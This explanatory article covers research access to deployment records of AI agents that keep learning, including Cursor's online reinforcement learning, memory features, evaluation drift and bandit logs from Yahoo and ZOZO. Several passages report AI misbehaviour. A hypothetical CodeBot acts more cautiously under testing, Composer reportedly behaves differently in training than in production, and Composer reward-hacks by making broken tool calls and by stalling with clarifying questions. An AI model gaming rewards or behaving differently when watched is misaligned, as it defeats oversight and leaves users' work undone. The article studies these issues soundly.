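# Academic access to deployment data from AI agents that keep learning

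## What learning agents are and what their deployment records contain

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions as well as writing text. It may search files, run code, book a trip or send a message by calling other programs, known as tools. Many agents stay the same after release until the developer ships a new version. A learning agent undergoes lasting changes between versions because of what happens in use. A correction from one user, a failed task or a rejected suggestion alters how it handles later requests, sometimes those of other people.

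Deployment data, the records of an agent in real use, contain the evidence of such changes. They cover requests, actions, tool calls, results and users' reactions. The company that runs the agent normally holds these records, so academic researchers who want to know what an agent learned, from whom and with what effect need permission to see them or have to collect their own data. The records they would need depend on which part of the agent changes.

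### Three kinds of change after release

A language model computes each word or action using a very large set of numbers called weights, and a weight update changes those numbers. To update a model based on its use, the developer usually turns users' behaviour or the results of tasks into a score, the reward signal, and adjusts the weights so that highly scored actions become more likely. This is called reinforcement learning. At least one seller of coding agents, Cursor, has used it to train on its customers' interactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported new weights as often as every five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which Cursor published on 26 March 2026. Such cases are still exceptions among language models. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes the current generation as largely static because of catastrophic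 forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task tends to lose some of its skill at old ones.

Agent memory is text or data that an agent stores from earlier sessions and reads later, while its weights stay the same. Commercial products now routinely use it. OpenAI distinguishes three stages in ChatGPT: saved memories in 2024, saved memories plus a first version of a background process called "dreaming" in 2025, and a third version of dreaming in 2026. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, dreaming combines details from many conversations without waiting for an instruction to remember them. It also revises what it has stored. In an OpenAI example reported in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, a note about going to Singapore in July becomes, after the trip, a note about having gone. According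 to the same article, OpenAI admits that users cannot see all of the resulting profile.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells memory to businesses as part of Claude Managed Agents, a service for running agents. It added its own form of dreaming on 6 May 2026, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). The process reads an existing memory and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and writes a new memory without changing the old one, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*. Anthropic launched it as a research preview, not a finished product.

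The remaining kind consists of edits to an agent's instructions or tools. Every agent works from a standing text that tells the model its job and rules, along with descriptions of the tools it may call, and editing these changes how the agent behaves. Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* describes how the company automated this editing in Foundry, its platform for building agents. A separate model reads the traces of failed tasks (a trace is the step-by-step record of one task, including tool calls and their results) and proposes new wording. The system scores each proposal on the same set of test cases, and a developer approves or rejects the best one. If approved, it becomes the next version. In a demonstration by Microsoft (2026), an agent's score rose from 0.60 to 0.92 with no retraining, though the company chose both the agent and the test. The optimizer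 and Foundry's options for training models were still in preview as of November 2026, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026).

In late 2026, most commercial learning happens in text. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that researchers also largely treat the problem as one of managing what the model reads. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* calls today's continual learning "entirely explicit", meaning that it consists of text files that software puts in front of the model at the right moment. Cursor's practice is an exception, but the description is fair for the large chat assistants. It is unclear whether weight updates will spread. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out, and then questions, the view that a model able to read six months of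 its past work at once would not need new weights.

Outside researchers can read a stored note or an edited instruction if someone gives it to them. They can't read a weight update in the same way, and have to compare the model's behaviour before and after to find out what it did. *Continual Learning Bench*, a test that covers six fields from software engineering to forecasting disease outbreaks, measures what an agent gains from experience separately from what it could already do. It found that agents often overfit to what they had just observed. An entry in memory is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned anything useful, or that it acts differently at all.

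### From frozen models to continual learning

Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate the frozen version and release it. User feedback may go into a later version, which goes through the same steps. In continual learning, the model keeps updating while people use it, and has to do so without losing what it already knew.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, call the usual practice "train-then-fix" and argue that it is wrong for most real deployments. Their subject is reinforcement learning, in which a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action. They describe an agent by its learning rule, σ, which takes the agent's whole history of actions and observations and returns a policy from the set Π that the agent is able to represent (strictly, a probability distribution over that set):

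σ : H → Δ(Π)

Under train-then-fix, an agent stops searching the set of policies Π after training and uses one policy for every history that follows, whereas a continual learner never stops searching. Under a definition that follows earlier work by Abel and colleagues, a problem is one of continual reinforcement learning when the best agents for it never stop learning.

Behdin and colleagues use the term "measurable deployment" for the setting in which agents should keep learning. In this setting, the agent lacks the capacity, time or computing power to reach the best possible policy, and a reward signal that measures how well it is doing remains available after release. A draughts program that has provably solved the game fails the first condition, since it has nothing left to learn. A robot vacuum cleaner in a private home comes close to failing the second, because feedback there is sporadic.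 Because the definition concerns the setting, it also covers agents that do not learn. Behdin and colleagues complain that many companies have reliable feedback, such as clicks, revenue or accepted suggestions, but keep their policies fixed anyway. These companies can therefore collect data that could be used for learning well before their agents begin to learn.

They give four reasons why a deployed agent's world keeps changing, and one of their cases, the ride-hailing company Lyft, illustrates most of them. In 2021 Lyft began using a system that assigns drivers to riders and updates itself from the results.

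- The agent's own actions change the world. Sending a driver across town removes that driver from one district and adds one to another, which alters every later match.
- Conditions also change for reasons outside the agent's control, as when demand for rides varies with the season.
- People revise the goal. A regulator may add a safety constraint, or managers may decide that short waiting times matter more than they did, and the reward then favours different actions.
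- Situations arise that no finite period of training contained, such as the crowd leaving a popular concert.

Lyft estimated that its system for matching drivers with riders brought in more than $30 million in additional revenue a year. The company was assessing its own product, on a task where success is easy to measure. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that their argument applies only where the reward signal exists and can be trusted.

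### How an evaluation expires

A safety test of an agent that keeps changing applies only to the version tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Before release, testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes and writes secure code by default. These findings hold until the next version if CodeBot's weights are frozen, but they may not if every accepted, rejected or corrected suggestion changes the weights.

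Over six months, CodeBot works with security researchers, who have good reasons to discuss vulnerabilities, and it learns more about how to exploit vulnerabilities. Other users object when it refuses their requests. Many of them have honest purposes, so updates that reward user satisfaction gradually make CodeBot more willing to comply. CodeBot may also learn to distinguish formal, systematic questioning from everyday work, and behave more cautiously when it is questioned that way. Nobody has attacked CodeBot, but the test report now describes a model that is no longer in service. More frequent testing is an imperfect remedy because the model also learns from the tests.

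CodeBot is a thought experiment, and the essay does not measure such drift in a real product. It explains that what a model learns from refusal training is stored in the same weights as everything else, so an update meant to improve the code it writes can also weaken its refusals. The essay limits its claim to weights and excludes memory and document retrieval, because a harmful document can be deleted, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

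That limit looks too narrow for the agents now on sale. Qiu (2026) points out in *Context Scaling* that stored material can change an agent's behaviour without changing its weights, even after a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) has passed its safety evaluation. The evaluation can therefore go out of date. A poisoned summary can carry an error from session to session, and repeated changes to stored text can shift what the agent refuses. Deleting the entry responsible may be easy, but someone first has to know that it is there.

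Behdin and colleagues argue that freezing an agent does not prevent its performance from degrading. They tested this with a simulated pendulum whose joint rusts. As friction built up, the policy that had stopped learning failed, while the one that kept learning held its performance. A toy simulation cannot show how large the effect is in commercial agents, but the principle is hard to dispute, and it means that tests of frozen agents become outdated, as tests of learning agents do. When a frozen agent's results get worse, an investigator can look for the cause in the users, the tools or the surrounding world. With a learning agent, the cause may also be a change in the agent itself, so separating the causes requires records of both the agent and its surroundings.

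Companies already adapt their models by retraining them every few weeks or months. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate learning rule, but object that engineers decide when the model has become bad enough to retrain, whereas a continual learner would trigger its own updates. For outside researchers, what triggers an update matters less than how much time passes between versions and whether anyone kept them. Cursor's loop had human engineers, distinct checkpoints and automatic tests before each release, so it does not fit the Oxford essay's description of a model that changes with no natural boundary between versions. But an interval of five hours is too short for an outside institute to carry out the structured expert questioning that the essay uses as its example of a serious evaluation.

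Among the essay's proposals, two bear directly on records. An update log would set down in detail what a model learned from deployment, so that investigators could later work out how its behaviour changed. A drift bound would require the model in use to stay within some measurable distance of the version that testers examined, with a new evaluation whenever it strays too far. If θ₀ stands for the evaluated version and θₜ for the version in use at time t, the rule is

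d(θ₀, θₜ) ≤ ε

where ε is the permitted drift. The difficulty is the distance d, which the essay leaves open. One could compare the weights themselves, but a small numerical change may matter a great deal and a large one hardly at all. One could compare answers to a fixed set of questions, but a model that behaves differently under test, as CodeBot might, would pass. A sounder measure would have to include behaviour in real use, and that again means deployment data.

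Anthropic offers its customers a partial version of an update log, covering only memory. Its *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log that shows which agent and session a memory came from and lets developers return to an earlier version. Developers can also redact content from the history, which protects users but leaves gaps for anyone who later studies the log. An update log could also include the evidence for each change. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) examines what evidence should be required before an agent's proposed update lastingly alters the system. If a log kept this evidence, researchers could learn why a change went through as well as when.

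### What a full record would hold

Microsoft illustrates its optimizer with an invented agent that approves business travel, an example that also shows how much information a chat leaves out. An employee requests a $4,800 trip. The agent approves it without calling the tool that checks the department's budget, and the finance department complains. The optimizer then rewrites the agent's instruction to include a cost limit and a rule for escalating expensive trips. Given the same request, the agent now checks the budget, finds that the price exceeds the $3,000 limit and sends the case to a vice-president.

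Someone who had only the two chats would see the same request lead to different outcomes. New weights, a stored note about the complaint, or a change in the company's travel policy could each explain the difference. The real cause, a few added lines of instruction, appears in neither chat. To identify it, a record would need the following parts.

| Part of the record | What it would hold in the travel example |
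|---|---|
| Request | The employee's question and the price of the trip |
| Context | Everything else the model received, including the instruction then in force |
| Action | The tool calls the agent made, and its decision to approve |
| Tool results | What those tools returned, with nothing on the budget |
| User reaction | The finance department's complaint |
| Model version | The checkpoint that produced the decision |
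| Memory state | The notes from earlier sessions that the agent could read at that moment |
| Update history | The rewritten instruction, its date, the failures behind it and its test scores |

A deployment record needs separate entries for context and memory because an agent may store much that never reaches the model on a given occasion. A chat transcript may also omit information that the model used. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected applications such as Gmail, and none of this has to appear in the chat it influences. If an agent chooses among actions partly at random, the record should also give the propensity, which is the probability with which the agent chose the action it took.

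Qiu adds consent and the permissions attached to each source, and wants incident reports to trace a harmful decision to the retrieved passage, tool output, memory entry, policy change or model update that preceded it. A company can do this only if it has kept dated versions of everything that can change. Engineering advice conflicts on whether to keep them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, calls for versioned copies of prompts, tool descriptions and memory rules as well as models. Behdin and colleagues, who want fast learning, advise companies to treat checkpoints as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts". Following that advice literally could leave everyone, including the company's own staff, unable to reconstruct an agent's past.

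The update history also matters during training. MetaClaw, a system built by researchers at four American universities, turns failed tasks into new rules in the agent's instructions and updates the model's weights while the user is away from the keyboard. It trains only on data from after the latest rule change, because older data would penalise the model for mistakes that the new rule had already fixed, according to The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings*. An outside analyst who pooled records from before and after the change would also count those fixed mistakes against the current agent, and could not detect the error without a dated update history.

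### The ladder of access

Fuller records reveal more about the people in them. An agent's memory alone may hold a person's diet, travel plans and career goals. Companies and public bodies therefore grant different levels of access, roughly ordered from most to least restricted.

Published statistics give researchers the least access, because the company chooses what to measure, does the counting and releases the results. Aggregate access lets researchers ask their own questions, but they receive counts and descriptions of categories, never individual records. If the counts are labeled by version, they may be enough to show that refusals fell after a certain update, but they will rarely show why, because nobody outside the company can read the traces.

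De-identified records are individual records without names and other direct identifiers. Researchers can use them to follow what an agent did step by step, but there is a risk of re-identification, which means linking a record back to a person. Studying how a learning agent uses memory also requires longitudinal data, which are records that follow the same user or agent over time. Removing the codes that join one session to the next makes each session safer to share, but researchers can then no longer see the learning. Raw records keep the full text and the links between sessions. Researchers can answer more questions with them than with any other existing data, but raw records also expose users the most.

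Live experiments rank highest because they produce evidence that no archive contains. Researchers change what the agent does, or what it learns from, for some users or at some times, and compare the results. Before its worldwide launch, Lyft ran switchback tests, which alternate between policies in the running service. A change in the weather or the economy during the test affects both policies about equally, so the remaining difference is the effect of the policy. Stored records seldom allow such a clean comparison, because an update and a change in the world may happen in the same week. But live experiments affect people who came to the service for something else, and researchers need the company's active help as well as its permission to run them.

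A high rung of access does not guarantee a complete record. A university could hold millions of raw chats with no model versions attached and learn less about drift than it would from a weekly table of counts sorted by checkpoint. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also concludes that auditors of a continually learning system would need continuous access to its training data, updates and current weights, whereas a single visit before release used to be enough.

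## Cursor's coding agent, retrained on its users' behaviour every few hours

Cursor sells a code editor with AI features, and two of its models learn from the people who use them. Tab suggests a programmer's next change to the code, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Composer is an agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands in response to requests in plain language. Cursor first trained Tab on users' live reactions, then later applied a similar method to Composer. Most public information about the two systems comes from posts by Cursor's engineers.

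### The loop

Jackson and colleagues describe Composer's training as a cycle that takes about five hours.

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to its users.
2. Software in the editor records how users respond to the agent's work. One cycle collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.
3. Cursor's data pipelines convert these responses into reward signals.
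4. The training system calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and produces a new checkpoint.
5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
6. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one and the cycle starts again.

Cursor also trains its agent in simulated coding projects. Jackson and colleagues consider the computer in such a simulation easier to imitate than the person, so a simulated user introduces errors that real users do not. In an interview, Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor said that the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one, and that it behaves differently in training than in production. In this respect it partly resembles the imaginary CodeBot, which grew more cautious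 under formal questioning. This also casts some doubt on the fifth step, since a checkpoint that behaves differently in a simulation could pass the tests and still do worse in production.

### Why the method needs fresh data

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the objective using Tab, where each action is small and the user reacts at once. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can then set a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

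0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 0.25. At a 40% chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns 0.15 on average. At 10% it loses 0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. The reward in the actual product is more complicated, because it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code. Jain does not give the full formula.

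Cursor could have left the model unchanged and filtered its suggestions. GitHub's Copilot, a rival coding assistant, did this in 2022, according to an analysis by Parth Thakkar that Jain cites. A small separate model used 11 features to score each situation, and Copilot showed nothing if the score fell below 15%. An investigator with access to such a filter can read the score. Tab has no separate score, because any estimate it makes of whether a user will accept a suggestion is somewhere in its weights.

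To raise the reward, Cursor uses a policy gradient. Let s be the state of the user's code, a the model's action, θ the weights, and π(a | s, θ) the probability that the model chooses a in state s. The objective is the average reward, with states drawn from users' requests and actions drawn from the model:

J(θ) = E[R(s, a)]

The gradient of J is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the average reward fastest. The policy gradient theorem gives it as

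∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

For each recorded action, the training system calculates the change to the weights that would make that action more likely, and multiplies it by the reward. It then averages the results. Training this way makes the model more likely to produce suggestions similar to those users accepted and less likely to produce ones similar to those they rejected.

The average has to cover actions chosen by the model being trained. After one update, the existing records show the previous model's choices. They may be full of bad suggestions that the new model no longer makes, and they contain no reactions to suggestions that only the new model would make. Old records can be corrected statistically if someone stored the old model's probability of making each suggestion, but Cursor mainly avoids the problem by releasing the new checkpoint and collecting new data. Jackson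 and colleagues add that even fresh data give a noisy signal, and that training on older data would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Behdin and colleagues note that the need for fresh data comes from the chosen algorithm. Programmers' changing habits would require continued learning under any algorithm, but not necessarily a new release every few hours.

The formula also simplifies by treating each request as a separate event, although an accepted suggestion becomes part of the code the next request starts from. Behdin and colleagues classify this effect as probably present in Tab but not prominent.

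### The reported gains

According to Jain, Tab handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next update. If traffic were even through the day, 25 to 33 million requests would arrive in that time. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

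These two percentages nearly cancel out. If both are relative changes measured on comparable traffic, accepted suggestions per request changed by a factor of 0.79 × 1.28, or about 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer that they did not want. This helps someone trying to concentrate, but it is a smaller improvement than readers might assume from the 28% alone.

Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that focusing heavily on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions, so the company began to optimise for text that users accept and then keep. Tab's reward partly corrects for this bias towards short suggestions by taking their size into account.

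Cursor's measures for Composer are closer to what GitHub wanted. Jackson and colleagues tested Composer 1.5 behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user. They used an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users at the same time. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%, and the wait for a response fell by 10.3%.

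All these figures come from Cursor. The post on Composer does not give the size of the groups, the length of the test or the margin of error, and changes of 2 or 3% are hard to interpret without them. Answers also came sooner, which may have reduced complaints even if the code was no better. Behdin and colleagues present Tab as a successful case of continual reinforcement learning, but they rely on Cursor's figures and so do not independently confirm them.

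### Higher reward without better work

Jackson and colleagues also report two cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets a higher reward without doing what its developers wanted. Both began with something the reward left out.

Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained a broken tool call, so Composer could be penalised for failing a hard task but not for making a broken call on it. Composer began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues describe this as deliberate, but a policy gradient can produce the same result without intent. Penalising an action makes it less likely, and because the probabilities must add up to one, other actions become more likely, including those that are never penalised. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the training data as negative examples.

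The second case was harder to recognise, because Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by not writing any. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user for clarification. Nothing in the reward would eventually make asking another question score worse than attempting the edit, and without a correction the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise it.

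Tab's reward is similar in that showing no suggestion also earns zero. This is intended, because a programmer who is already typing benefits if Tab shows nothing when its confidence is low. But a programmer who has asked an agent to fix a fault needs the fault fixed. The same kind of incentive can therefore lead Tab to withhold poor suggestions and an agent to avoid the work it was given, and the acceptance rate may rise in both cases.

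Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide in live training than in simulation, because real users want their work done. They say each attempt at reward hacking "essentially becomes a bug report". This is plausible for faults that users notice and object to, but less convincing for faults they miss, such as a security hole in code that runs correctly, or for behaviour that pleases them and harms someone else. The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, which it failed to do in both cases. In the second, the company's monitoring exposed the problem, but an outsider without the same measurements could easily have mistaken the extra questions for courtesy.

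### A comparison from Tencent

The Chinese company Tencent has also trained its coding assistant, CodeBuddy, on records of its use, but with a different method. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes training on the code that the user eventually leaves in place, rather than on the user's immediate acceptance or rejection of a suggestion. When the assistant makes a suggestion, the system marks the text before and after the cursor. Once the user moves to another file or changes that surrounding text, the system extracts whatever is then between the two marked passages. A second language model cuts this down to the piece that the user needed at the time, and further checks remove faulty code, passwords and personal information. The assistant then learns to produce the remaining text by supervised training, which uses examples of correct answers. This method does not strictly need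 fresh data, because a user's finished code remains a usable example after the model has changed.

Dong and colleagues used 50,000 such examples for their main training. Over five months, the acceptance rate among developers at Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and the share of code written by the assistant rose from 35.2% to 38.3%. The team kept changing its methods during those months, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of the users' corrections. A comparison among external users is more informative because they had not supplied the training data. Their acceptance rate was 25.01% with the earlier model and 37.55% with the new one.

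Tencent's account includes more checkable details than Cursor's, such as the starting rates, the number of examples and the base model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. But these are still a company's measurements of its own product, and the underlying records contain private code. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the text a user leaves behind may be a hasty workaround, which the assistant would then learn as the right answer. They also found that training on too many examples where the correct response was to suggest nothing made the model offer help too rarely. Composer had developed a similar tendency with a quite different training method.

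### What an outsider could check

A researcher would need at least four kinds of records to test Cursor's claims. Cursor has disclosed parts of some of them in its posts and terms.

| Record | What it would help to settle | What Cursor has made public |
|---|---|---|
| Reward definition | Whether a higher reward meant better work | A simplified example for Tab, and partial descriptions of what counts for Composer |
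| Checkpoint identifiers | Which version of the model gave a particular response | Product names such as Composer 1.5, and how often new checkpoints can appear |
| Experiment assignments | Whether the groups in an A/B test differed only in the model they received | Percentage changes, without the assignments or the size of the groups |
| User cohorts | Whose reactions trained the model, and whether other users benefited | Rules on whose data Cursor may use, without numbers |

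At one checkpoint every five hours, Cursor can produce as many as 144 versions a month, so the name Composer 1.5 is too coarse to show when a behaviour appeared or disappeared.

Outsiders can still test the product as customers, by submitting the same programming tasks every day and counting edits, questions and failed calls. This could reveal a large change in behaviour, but not which update caused it or which users' reactions led to it. Independent benchmarks have a similar limit. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that a later version, Composer 2.5, ranked third on a coding-agent index run by the firm Artificial Analysis, but lists the data for its additional pretraining and fine-tuning as undisclosed. The ranking shows that the model is capable, but not how much of that capability came from users.

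Cursor could publish some of the missing evidence without exposing anyone's code. For each checkpoint, it could report the number of tasks and the shares that ended in an edit, a clarifying question or an invalid tool call. Both reported cases of reward hacking should have affected these figures. Aggregate access alone could not show whether the additional clarifying questions were useful.

Cursor's plans would make this harder. Jackson and colleagues want to train on longer tasks, where users judge a complete result after several hours, and are exploring versions tailored to particular organisations. If those versions have different weights, a checkpoint identifier would have to include the customer as well as the date, and a finding about one customer's Composer might not hold for another's.

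### Whose data Cursor may use

The Privacy Mode setting determines whether a user's data can enter the training described above. If it is off, Cursor may store and use code, prompts and editor actions to improve its features and train its models, according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Cursor's *Privacy and data* stated in November 2026 that neither Cursor nor other model providers may train on a user's code if the setting is on. Individual users can turn Privacy Mode on in their settings. Team members have it on by default, and administrators can stop them from turning it off.

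The reactions that train Composer therefore probably come disproportionately from individual customers, although business customers can use the resulting model. It is not known whether the model also improves for people who write different kinds of code. Tencent's comparison with external users is one way to study this, and Cursor could do something similar by reporting results separately for customers with Privacy Mode on. Enterprise customers can also obtain audit logs of how their staff use the AI features, and could share them with researchers.

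SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, the day Cursor (2026) announced it. Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* gives the price as $60 billion. The central rule on training, the permission that applies when Privacy Mode is off, had the same wording in September as in June, according to copies kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms.

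Cursor revised some of the surrounding terms in July, before the sale closed. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* (2026) records that the revision removed the names of three companies that run models for Cursor and added SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) to the providers whose policies users should consult. The revision also deleted a footnote stating that Cursor would not share data with model providers for accounts created before 15 October 2025. Cursor replaced the passage on sharing at the same time, so it is unclear whether those users lost any protection in practice.

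Cursor has narrowed its promise about storage. In May 2026, its *Privacy and Data Governance* stated that model providers never stored code from users with Privacy Mode on. By November, the promise covered most models but excluded three Claude models, because Anthropic keeps their inputs and outputs for safety reviews. Anthropic does not use these records for training, and an administrator has to approve the models before they can be used. Cursor's June terms already allowed for such exceptions, so the purchase does not explain the change.

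More importantly, in July 2026 Cursor and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which they had trained together for work in fields such as law and finance as well as programming. Cursor says the training included trillions of tokens of its data on real interactions between developers and agents. Under Cursor's terms, this data should have come only from users with Privacy Mode off, but outsiders cannot confirm that. A study of what Cursor's users taught its models would now have to include Grok as well as Tab and Composer.

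The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes an internal inquiry that began after engineers noticed a possible problem in the weeks before the August launch of Grok Bot, a personal agent that Cursor was developing for SpaceX. The fact that Cursor investigated does not establish that confidential data reached SpaceX. The current terms leave users some uncertainty about whether Privacy Mode prevents training on Grok Bot data. On its help page, Cursor answers that question by saying that the product has "its own data flows" and referring readers to other documents. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing*, found in August that Cursor had switched on a new code-hosting service for paying customers without publishing data terms for it.

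The purchase may also change who supplies the reward signal. In August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop providing its models through Cursor, with a proposed end date of 12 November 2026. Programmers who preferred those models might leave Cursor or switch to Composer. If many switched to Composer, its figures could change because of new users, new weights, or both, and an outsider would need the cohort records and checkpoint identifiers to separate these effects.

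## How released logs from learning recommender systems are studied

Cursor published percentages from its A/B tests but not the records behind them. Yahoo and the Japanese company ZOZO have released records from simpler systems, detailed enough for academics to run their own analyses. At both companies, software chose an item to show a website visitor and recorded whether the visitor clicked on it. A recommender that updates itself from those clicks is a learning agent whose trace is one action and one result.

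A recommender's log contains no reactions to items that the system did not show. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, because a gambler choosing among several machines sees only what the chosen machine pays.

### Yahoo's front-page news logs

In 2009 the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page featured one news article with a large picture. Human editors refreshed a pool of about 20 articles every hour, and software chose which one to feature. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) looked for a way to test new selection algorithms without trying each one on live visitors. The researchers, all at Yahoo, used a "random bucket", a group of visitors for whom the software chose an article from the pool at random, with equal chances. Between 1 and 10 November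 2009 the bucket produced about 40 million events. Each event recorded features of the visitor (such as age and gender), the article shown and whether the visitor clicked.

To test a new algorithm, the researchers replayed the log. They gave the algorithm one logged visit at a time and had it choose an article to feature. If it chose the article that the visitor had actually seen, they kept the event and let the algorithm learn from whether the visitor clicked. Otherwise they discarded the event. With K articles in the pool, every event has the same 1/K chance of being kept, whichever article the algorithm chooses, so the kept events are a fair sample of all visits. With 20 articles, the method keeps only about 2 million of 40 million events.

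*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) had already sketched this method. Li and colleagues proved that its estimates are unbiased and compared them with live results. They took the articles that an algorithm had featured for another group of visitors over the same ten days, replayed those choices on the random bucket, and got daily click rates very close to the live ones. Algorithms that learned while they ran were harder to check because business rules sometimes forced an article into the panel at times that nobody had logged. These rules shifted the results of different algorithms by similar proportions, so the researchers could still use replay to compare the algorithms, but not to recover their true click rates. They also divided the published figures by an undisclosed constant to protect business information, so readers could not have learned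 the true rates anyway.

Yahoo offered logs from this panel to academics as R6A and R6B, part of Webscope, which Digital Trends describes as a library of anonymised user data for non-commercial research. Researchers used them to compare bandit algorithms on data from real visitors instead of simulated ones. A course competition at National Taiwan University used data processed from R6B, in which each row had a timestamp, an item, a click indicator and a list of user features. The organisers encouraged students to measure how much a model gained from "peeping" at later data, which is only possible when rows are dated.

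### ZOZO's Open Bandit Dataset

Yahoo's released logs came from a single policy for choosing articles. Outsiders could use them to predict the click rate of a different policy, but had no live results to check the prediction against. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) made such checks possible in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* by releasing logs from two policies that ZOZO had run side by side on ZOZOTOWN, Japan's largest online fashion shop. The experiment lasted seven days in late November 2019 and produced about 26 million rows.

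The software recommended items uniformly at random for about a tenth of the rows and used Thompson sampling for the rest. Thompson sampling is a simple learning rule that tracks an estimate of each item's click rate and how uncertain that estimate is. For each visitor, the software drew one plausible click rate per item and showed the three items with the highest draws. Items with little data were sometimes shown because their draws varied widely, but items with proven high click rates appeared most often.

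In the campaign that covered all types of item, visitors clicked on 0.50% of the recommendations from Thompson sampling and 0.35% of the random ones. Based on these rates and those from the men's and women's campaigns, ZOZO gave up an estimated 4,200 clicks in a week to collect its random data. That is a small loss for a large shop, but a company could hardly let an agent that books surgery or moves money act at random for a tenth of its customers.

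Each row contains a timestamp, the item, its position on the screen, whether the visitor clicked, scrambled codes for features such as age and gender, and the propensity, which is the probability that the policy would show that item in that position. Thompson sampling does not compute this probability when it chooses items, so Saito and colleagues reconstructed it afterwards by running the policy many times in simulation. This method requires the parameters used during the experiment, which ZOZO had kept but a company that overwrites old versions would not have.

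By the time the paper was published, other researchers had used the dataset to test new ways of estimating a policy's value and to study bandits whose rewards drift over time. Saito and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset covers only two policies and that their analysis assumes a click on one item does not depend on the two items beside it. The listed fields also include no identifier that links a customer's visits, so researchers cannot follow a customer through the week.

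### Inverse propensity scoring

Replay requires the logged recommendations to have been chosen at random, and it discards most of the data. Inverse propensity scoring keeps every record and works when recommendations had unequal probabilities of being chosen, as long as the log includes those probabilities.

Let x be the context of a request, a the action, r̄(x, a) the average reward for that action in that context, and p(a | x) the probability with which the logged system chose it. A researcher wants the average reward that a new policy π would have earned. In a given context this is the sum of π(a | x) r̄(x, a) over all actions. The log, however, contains actions in the proportions p, not π. Multiplying and dividing by p corrects for this:

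Σ π(a | x) r̄(x, a) = Σ p(a | x) · [π(a | x) / p(a | x)] · r̄(x, a)

The right-hand side is an average over actions drawn the way the system really drew them, so the n logged records can estimate it. With rᵢ for the reward in record i and pᵢ for its propensity, the estimate is

V(π) ≈ (1/n) Σ rᵢ · π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ

A record counts double if the new policy would have chosen the recorded action twice as often as the old policy did. The method fails if the new policy would take an action that the old policy had no chance of taking, because the log then has no records of that action to weight.

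Suppose an agent can handle a request in two ways, A and B, and uses B more often in the first week. An update then makes it use A more often, and in the same week users start sending harder requests.

| | Chance of choosing A | Successes with A | Successes with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, 1,000 requests | 0.2 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| Week 2, 1,000 harder requests | 0.8 | 320 of 800 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
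| Both weeks pooled | | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 460 of 1,000 (46%) |

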